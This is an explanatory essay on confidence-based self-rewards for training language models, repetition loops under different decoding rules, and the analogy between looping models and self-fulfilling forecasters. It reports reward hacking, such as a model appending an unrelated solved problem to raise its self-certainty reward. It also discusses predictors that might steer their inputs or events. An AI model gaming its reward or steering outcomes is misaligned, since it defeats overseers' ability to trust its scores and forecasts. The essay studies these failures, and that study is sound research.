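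A constant output can earn the highest possible reward under these methods. Entropy can't be negative, so the best possible entropy reward is zero, and a model that always gives the same character a probability of 1 receives it for every prompt. Its attempts also always agree, which earns full reward under majority voting. Self-certainty has no maximum and keeps rising as the probabilities of the other tokens approach zero.

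A model that answers every question correctly and with complete confidence would earn the same entropy or voting reward as one that is equally confident but wrong. Which one training produces therefore depends on where the model starts and which changes are easiest to learn.

### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, did almost as well as training with correct answers. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on 500 competition mathematics problems from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for the same reinforcement learning method with a reward for correct answers. Intuitor scored higher on a programming test, 15.3% compared with 8.5%, although neither model had trained on programming problems. Shafayat and colleagues' voting reward matched training with correct answers at first, and at its peak roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy.

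Such rewards can work because a model is often more confident when it is right. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues tested this by training a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its most probable answer switched between right and wrong. Training on problems the model got wrong could still help it with other problems, if it tended to be more confident in the correct answers to those.

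Part of the improvement comes from better formatting. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted how many of about 500 answers were correct and how many were also in the required format.

| Training steps | Correct and in the right format | Correct in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but its separate counts add up to 261, so it appears to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.) After 20 steps, the model scored higher without solving more problems. After 40 steps, it kept the formatting gain but solved fewer problems. It also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in its reasoning.

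Results depend on the model's earlier training. Zhang and colleagues found little benefit for models already trained to follow instructions, while a Qwen model with extra mathematical training kept improving throughout their experiment. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that self-generated rewards worked for Qwen models in mathematics and science, where their earlier training was strong.

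### How confidence rewards fail

He and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings separately for each.

| Reward | Result of continued training |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Agreement with the majority | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Probability of the whole answer | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability per token | Repetition |
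| Low average entropy per token | Repetition |

The results for the last three rewards resemble failures of high-probability decoding. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an average surprise of 0.5 nats, and the model adds a 100-token loop with an average surprise of 0.01. The overall average falls to 0.255, so a reward for low average surprise rises although the answer is no better. The total surprise increases slightly, from 50 to 51, so a reward based on the probability of the whole text discourages the loop. But that reward favours stopping early even more, as beam search does.

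Zhao and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with an entropy reward. The model already tended to repeat itself, and after a few updates it produced the same character for every prompt. The larger Qwen2.5-3B at first improved about as much as it did with a self-certainty reward, but then it steadily got worse and its answers grew longer.

Self-certainty was more stable in their experiments, but its stability depended on which model supplied the scores. When a frozen copy of the original model supplied them, the model being trained learned after about 100 updates to add an unrelated, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its reward and lowered its accuracy. This did not happen when the current model supplied the scores. Zhao and colleagues concluded that updating the scores prevents such exploitation, but He and colleagues trained for longer and found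 that self-certainty also led to a decline. Training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings they found.

A model can also become predictable only in the part of its output that earns the reward. On a set of 17,398 problems, accuracy under Shafayat and colleagues' voting reward peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model wrote nearly random tokens followed by almost the same final answer for every problem. The vote compared only final answers, so the text before them could be unpredictable without reducing the reward.

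### Why training on more problems can make collapse more likely

He and colleagues found that majority-vote training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this by separating what a model learns about each problem from what it learns about all of them.

Consider many yes-or-no problems with three sampled answers each. If the probability of "yes" is p, the average push towards "yes" is

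p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

Suppose half the problems have a p of 0.6 and half have a p of 0.4. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel. If chance moves the values to 0.62 and 0.42, the pushes become +0.057 and −0.039, and their average is now towards "yes". Parameters that affect every problem in the same way get this average push, so the small bias grows.

At the same time, training makes the model more confident about each problem separately. Once those probabilities are above about 79% or below about 21%, a shared bias shrinks instead of growing. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training, so the model stays undecided for longer and the bias has more time to spread.

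Ding tested this on a small transformer that had to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The ordinary network often collapsed into giving the same answer to every input, especially when it trained on more problems or started out less certain. A version that could not have a general bias towards one answer never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added such a bias back.

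An extra reward for using both answers equally often stopped the network from always giving the same answer. Accuracy still fell to chance because the network's answers followed a pattern unrelated to the task.

Stopping early can preserve the gains, but a developer needs some problems with known answers to see when accuracy peaks. He and colleagues also recommend keeping the training set small or using outside checks, such as running a program or verifying a proof. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that rewards based on outside checks can also reduce entropy sharply. But under such rewards, a model that gave the same answer to every problem would be rewarded only where that answer was correct.

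## Where the comparison with self-fulfilling forecasts holds and where it breaks

A reward for confidence can make a model's output more predictable, much as scoring forecasters on the outcomes they cause can make events more predictable. Ordinary repetition loops arise without any such reward. To call a looping model a small working example of a self-fulfilling forecaster, one has to accept five premises:

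1. The model's outputs become its inputs.
2. The predictor chooses those outputs.
3. It chooses them because they make later text easier to predict.
4. The result is the most predictable continuation available.
5. A forecaster with influence over events would do the same.

Steven Byrnes came close to this claim in the forum post *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), which argued that a system trained only to fill in missing data might start giving manipulative answers once those answers affected what it saw next. A commenter called interstice noted a resemblance to the degenerate output GPT-2 produces when a program searches for high-likelihood text, but denied that ordinary training encourages such manipulation.

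### Outputs that become inputs

Byrnes calls an environment interactive if a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states. Generating text is interactive by this definition, but pretraining is not.

The premise therefore holds for generation, but it isn't obvious what the model is forecasting. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token of a human document, but during generation the decoding rule picks the next token. If the model's probabilities count as a forecast of that pick, the decoding rule acts as f, the function that turns a forecast into an actual probability. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the model gives one a probability of 0.6.

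| Decoding rule | Actual probability of that token | Forecasts that are fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.60 | All of them |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 0.69 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 and 1, ignoring ties |

Under pure sampling, every forecast a model makes of its own output is correct. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss what might happen if a powerful model came to believe it was predicting its own output. Almost anything it wrote would then be a valid prediction, so its behavior would be very hard to guarantee. The model might come to this belief by recognizing text it had written, or by inferring that it was the likely author. Hubinger and colleagues think recognizing such text could be easier than writing text that passes for human, because some things, such as the factors of a very large number, are easier to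 check than to produce.

Self-prediction would not necessarily lead to loops. If every continuation is a correct prediction, a repetitive one is no more accurate than any other. Rewarding the expected log score would favor repetition, because the score is highest when the model is certain. Hubinger and colleagues think the main problem with self-prediction is that it makes models less useful, and that developers would have to solve this anyway. They hope models will instead continue any text as if it had appeared on the internet, whoever wrote it.

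Base models, which have had only pretraining, seem to treat their own text roughly as they treat any other text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had Llama-3.1-70B read answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and four other models. The further-trained version made much more confident predictions when it read its own answers, but the base version showed almost no difference. The effect was also close to zero in further-trained models of about 2 billion parameters. So GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters, probably doesn't need to recognise its own text to loop.

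Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the effect as a sign that further training moves models from simulating a character towards acting as one. They also suggest a simpler explanation, in which training makes a model more confident about assistant replies and unsurprising replies then increase that confidence. Under either explanation, a model can recognise its own text without trying to make its future inputs predictable.

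### The decoding rule's part in the choice

Repetition loops depend on how the decoding rule selects tokens from the model's probabilities, as well as on feeding those tokens back into the context. Greedy decoding and pure sampling both add every chosen token to the context, but in GPT-2 Large, greedy decoding usually looped and pure sampling almost never did.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found the same thing in a newer model, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. They generated 20 continuations of web text at each of several temperatures and tracked the entropy of the next-token predictions. As the text grew longer, entropy stayed roughly level at a temperature of 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at a high temperature. The model and the feedback were the same each time, so the difference came from the decoding rule.

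They also found a likely reason. They added one token to a fixed context and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed, which approximately followed

(H′ − H) / H ≈ k × (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before the new token, S is that token's surprise, and H′ is the entropy afterward. The sensitivity k was similar in all the conditions tested. On web text β was close to zero, so entropy tended to fall after an unusually predictable token and rise after an unusually surprising one. Pure sampling draws tokens whose average surprise is H, so these changes roughly cancel. Greedy decoding takes the least surprising token, whose surprise cannot exceed H, so it repeatedly pushes entropy down.

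By contrast, β was strongly negative for the further-trained model at the start of a chat reply, so entropy fell even when the new token was exactly as surprising as expected. This is some evidence that the predictor itself can drift towards predictability. But the measurement covered only the first token of replies to 20 prompts, and that token may determine much of the reply without starting a continuing decline in entropy.

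Pure sampling feeds a base model's output back into it without a sharpening rule. Over longer texts, this tends to make the output less predictable, whereas the comparison with self-fulfilling forecasts requires feedback to make it more predictable. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* measured entropy in 5,000 continuations per model and dataset, each up to 1,024 tokens long, using base models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Entropy per token rose as the generated text grew longer, while the models' average log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. Larger models showed little improvement in this respect on encyclopedia articles and stories, but they did improve on code.

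One could reply that the predictor and the decoding rule form a single system, which does select its own inputs. A newspaper's forecast likewise depends on a statistical model and on editors who decide what to print. On this view, greedy decoding resembles an editor who turns a 60% chance of a bank run into a headline announcing one. The premise then holds, but the comparison is as much about how forecasters publish predictions as about how they make them.

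### How small errors can trap a sampler

Pure sampling can also get stuck if the predictor is slightly wrong. Suppose that ordinary text enters a loop with probability a at each token, and that a loop ends with probability b at each token. In the long run, as many texts must enter loops as leave them:

(1 − looping share) × a = looping share × b

Solving for the looping share gives

looping share = a / (a + b)

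| Entry rate a | Exit rate b | Long-run share of looping text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 91% |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 100% |

Suppose the rates in the top row are those of real text, and the model's only error is to make entering a loop ten times too likely. The share of looping text rises from 1% to 9%, but the error adds only about 0.00007 nats per token to the model's log loss on ordinary text. The error would also tend to be hard to see in short samples. If every text starts out normal, fewer than 2% are looping after 200 tokens, and the share approaches 9% only after a few thousand.

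Errors in the exit rate b matter just as much. The formula treats b as constant, but self-reinforcement lowers it as a phrase repeats, so a loop that continues past its first few copies may last much longer than its early exit rate suggests. Under greedy decoding, b is zero whenever every token of the loop ranks first, even if the predictor assigns a fair probability to leaving the loop.

A perfect predictor would enter and leave loops at the same rates as its training text, so pure sampling would produce loops no more often than they occur in that text. A trap under pure sampling is therefore evidence of predictor error if loops are rare in the training text, but a trap under greedy decoding is not.

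A trap need not be predictable, either. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* describes a simplified model that draws single words at random. If it produces a word that it saw only once in training, it draws from a disordered distribution for the rest of the text. Here b is zero, and the entry rate depends on m, the number of words seen in training:

a ∝ m^(1/α − 1)

α describes how quickly word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. It is about 1.5 for the code the study examined, so a thousand times more data would cut the entry rate to a tenth. For ordinary text α is close to 1. At 1.1, the same increase in data would cut the entry rate by less than half. Feedback leads to a lasting trap in this example, but the result is incoherence instead of repetition.

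### Three ways to choose the next token

A system can fall into a predictable state without choosing it because it is predictable. Suppose a predictor gives token x a probability of 0.2 and token y 0.3, and spreads the rest thinly over many others. Token x leads into a loop in which each token has a probability of 0.99. Token y, like every token except x, leads to ordinary text in which the most likely token at each step has a probability of 0.3.

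| Decoding rule | Calculation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.3 for y is more than 0.2 for x | y |
| Search over three tokens | 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.196 for x, and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 for y | x |
| Pure sampling | A random draw | x one time in five |

Only the search chooses x because of what follows it. Greedy decoding considers just the next token and avoids the loop in this case. Pure sampling enters the loop with the probability the predictor assigns to x. A complete search over 20 tokens would choose x even if its probability were 1 in 20 billion, although a narrow beam search would probably drop such an unlikely token at the first step.

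Greedy loops, the most familiar kind, therefore arise without any selection for future predictability.

Byrnes imagined a predictor that works more like the search, considering several stories about where a text is heading and picking the most coherent one. Asked to complete a sentence about a new European Union law, it might write a bizarre plea for someone to feed it zeros. The plea is an unlikely continuation, but the long run of zeros that might follow would be very easy to predict.

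In another example, engineers ask a system to name a promising solar cell material, then train it on articles about whatever it names. Byrnes suggested that the system might avoid naming pyrite if articles about pyrite were confusing. Interstice replied that a system that samples from its distribution would name pyrite with the same probability it assigned to pyrite being the answer. The chain rule supports this, because the probability of "pyrite" is the sum of its joint probabilities with every article that might follow, and splitting that sum among many confusing articles doesn't reduce it.

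Byrnes agreed that avoiding pyrite would be illogical, but thought a practical system might still do it if it compared only a few specific continuations. An answer with 500 possible sequels would then be at a disadvantage against one with a single certain sequel. If the first answer has a probability of 90% and its sequels are equally likely, each continuation has a probability of 0.18%. The other answer, with a probability of 10% and one sequel, is about 56 times as probable as any of them. A low-entropy distractor becomes the most probable text for the same reason.

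Murphy and Kinniment (2022), in *Steering Behaviour*, distinguish myopic from non-myopic language models in terms of loss. A myopic model generates each token using only what it learned for minimising the loss on that token. A non-myopic model may incur a higher loss on the next token if this lowers the total over several tokens. They see no obvious reason for next-token training to produce non-myopic models.

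A model can anticipate later words and still be myopic in this sense. A commenter on their post gave GPT-3 a description of a tiger and found that it preferred "a" to "an" before the animal's name, as if it had already inferred the noun. A similar test with an orangutan gave a nearly even split. Inferring the noun helps a model predict the article itself, so the model doesn't have to lose any accuracy on the current token.

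Murphy and Kinniment also propose a test that closely resembles the choice between x and y. In their test, the word "this" appears 9,999 times in varied sentences and once before a strange string of symbols, followed by a long run of the letter "a". A model that predicted the strange string after "this" would be giving up accuracy now for easy predictions later. Murphy and Kinniment would be surprised if GPT-3 did this. The test would have to use the model's next-token probabilities, because a program searching for likely text might choose the strange string even if the model correctly gave it a probability of 1 in 10,000.

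Murphy and Kinniment asked models to choose at random between a friendly answer and a toxic one, labelled A and B in varying order. Across more than 1,000 prompts, three of four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, favoured the letter of the friendly answer. The matching base models showed almost no preference. Murphy and Kinniment later realised that a model might simply have learned to avoid a letter printed beside offensive words. That would take no planning, although the result had at first looked like planning to avoid toxic text later.

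They still expect training on whole completions to encourage non-myopic behavior, because the feedback on each token then depends partly on the tokens after it. If the feedback rewards confidence, as in the experiments that ended in repetition, it favors early tokens that lead to predictable text. This training supplies the missing selection for predictability, but the best-known looping models never received it.

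A pretrained model might steer even though its training didn't reward steering. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model's predictions never affect its historical training data, so pretraining neither rewards nor penalises taking such effects into account. What the model does once its predictions do have effects depends on how it generalises. They add that when people feed a model's output back into it over many steps, a model that pursues goals might choose early predictions that make later ones easier. This is a reason to test for steering, although ordinary loops can occur without it.

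### A loop is stable, not optimal

A greedy loop persists because, given the copies already in the context, each token of the next copy is the most probable next token. Many different phrases can meet this condition, and the earlier text determines which one the model repeats. The loop is usually not the most predictable text available. Greedy decoding doesn't search for the most probable whole text, which in many models is empty.

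In the bank example too, the starting forecast determined where repeated updating settled, and neither end point had the highest expected score. A greedy loop therefore resembles a performatively stable forecast more than a performatively optimal one. Exact search is closer to optimisation, but it often returns an empty text, which has no obvious counterpart in forecasting. The nearest may be Hubinger and colleagues' observation that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. There too, an outcome can be predictable because very little happens.

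Loops and steered forecasts can also differ in what becomes more predictable. A forecaster who steers can raise the expected log score by lowering H, the entropy of the outcome, as well as D, the penalty for inaccuracy. The table gives H and D for the four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin and for a loop in which one token has probability 0.99 and a single alternative has 0.01. In the table, the outcome is the token that the decoding rule picks.

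| Decoding rule | Context | Entropy of the outcome, H | Inaccuracy, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | Ordinary text | 1.21 | 0 |
| Pure sampling | Loop | 0.06 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | Ordinary text | 0 | 0.82 |
| Greedy decoding | Loop | 0 | 0.01 |

Under greedy decoding, the model and the prompt determine the whole text. Anyone with a copy of the program could work out every token in advance, whether or not the text loops, so H is zero throughout. Entering a loop improves the score only because the model gives higher probability to the tokens greedy decoding would have picked anyway. Under pure sampling, a loop does lower H, as steering would, but pure sampling seldom loops, which weakens the comparison.

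Readers can't run the model in their heads, and they do find a loop easier to predict than ordinary prose, so a defender of the comparison could say that this standard is too high. The objection is fair about how the text looks to a reader, but a greedy loop's low perplexity isn't evidence that feedback has made an uncertain outcome more certain.

### From generated text to events in the world

The decoding rule determines which token comes next, but whether a bank suffers a run depends on people the forecaster doesn't control. Their reaction may also make the forecast less likely to come true, and LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls such forecasts self-refuting. Greedy decoding can never refute the model's prediction, because it always picks the token the model rates most probable. The comparison therefore doesn't extend to self-refuting forecasts, such as a forecast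 of light traffic that causes congestion.

The difference is smaller when a language model works as an agent, because its context then also contains search results, program output and other responses that neither the predictor nor the decoding rule controls. Asvin G. and Lindsey note that they did not test such mixed contexts, so it's unclear whether the confidence they measured would persist there.

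Whether a forecaster would drift towards predictable outcomes depends on its training and on how people respond. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model trained on historical share prices and news, whose users trade on its predictions. If it predicts a fall, users sell and the price drops. Each user is better off selling, even if everyone would have preferred the price to rise. Like a pretrained language model, this model was never rewarded in training for influencing events. Rewarding it for accuracy after its forecasts have taken effect would encourage forecasts that make prices more predictable.

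A prediction also influences the outcome much more in decoding than in forecasting. Under greedy decoding, a token with a probability of 0.31 is certain to appear if the next most probable token has 0.30. A published forecast usually changes the chance of an event by much less, although even a nearly accurate forecast can sometimes have a large effect.

People can usually spot a repetition loop within a few lines, and a simple program can count the copies, but a forecast that has steered events looks like a successful one because the outcome matches it. Hubinger and colleagues think that human review might make such forecasts harder to detect. If people act only on forecasts of good outcomes, a predictor that searches for forecasts that come true has to find futures that look good to people, and these may not be good. Some loops are also hard to see, such as when a reasoning model keeps rephrasing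 an idea before it repeats any sentence. But an engineer can rerun a model from any point in its text, whereas nobody can repeat a bank run with a different forecast.

Low entropy is not harmful in itself, although the comparison can also suggest that predictable outcomes are bad. Hubinger and colleagues argue that highly predictable worlds are generally not good, which is a sound reason not to select for predictability. But a safe bank can be as predictable as a failing one, and a correct proof may leave little doubt about its next line. Very low entropy is also normal in useful answers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token on its own chat replies, compared with 1.74 on web text.

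Low entropy can reduce variety even before any loop appears. Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies to each of eight prompts asking for an open choice, such as a food or a sport, and the further-trained model covered fewer topics than the base model every time. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* also reports that the largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy compared with their average surprisal on human text. Lost variety is harder to notice than a repeated sentence because each reply may look fine on its own.

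The two cases would be more alike if, during training, a model's outputs affected its later inputs and its reward depended on how well it predicted those inputs. The solar cell system would meet both conditions if its designers scored it on its total accuracy, including its accuracy on the articles it received because of its answer. It could then raise its score by naming a material whose literature is easy to predict.

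Byrnes suggested several ways to avoid this, such as fixing the training data in advance, restoring an earlier state of the network after each answer, or clearing its short-term memory before it reads the resulting articles. Byrnes expected at least one to work for interactions that engineers set up deliberately, but not necessarily for those that a capable system might infer on its own. Hubinger and colleagues considered asking a model to predict a world in which nobody sees its predictions. They were generally pessimistic about this, partly because other predictors might still anticipate what the model would have said and act on it.

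| Feature | Looping language model | Forecaster with influence | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs affect later inputs | Yes in generation, no in pretraining | Yes, if it learns from later events | Partly |
| What settles the outcome | The decoding rule | People and events | No |
| Predictions can defeat themselves | Not under greedy decoding | Yes | No |
| Several outcomes can sustain themselves | Yes, many phrases can loop | Often | Yes |
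| Early differences can decide the result | Yes | Yes, with several stable outcomes | Yes |
| Selection for later predictability | Only with search or suitable rewards | Only with suitable rewards or selection | Depends on the setup |
| Source of the better score | Accuracy under greedy decoding, lower entropy under sampling | Lower entropy, when it steers | Only under sampling |
| Strength of influence | Complete under greedy decoding | Usually partial | No |
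| Visibility of the failure | Usually obvious | May look like success | No |
| Low entropy means harm | Often in stories, not in mathematics | Depends on the outcome | Yes, in that it depends on the case |
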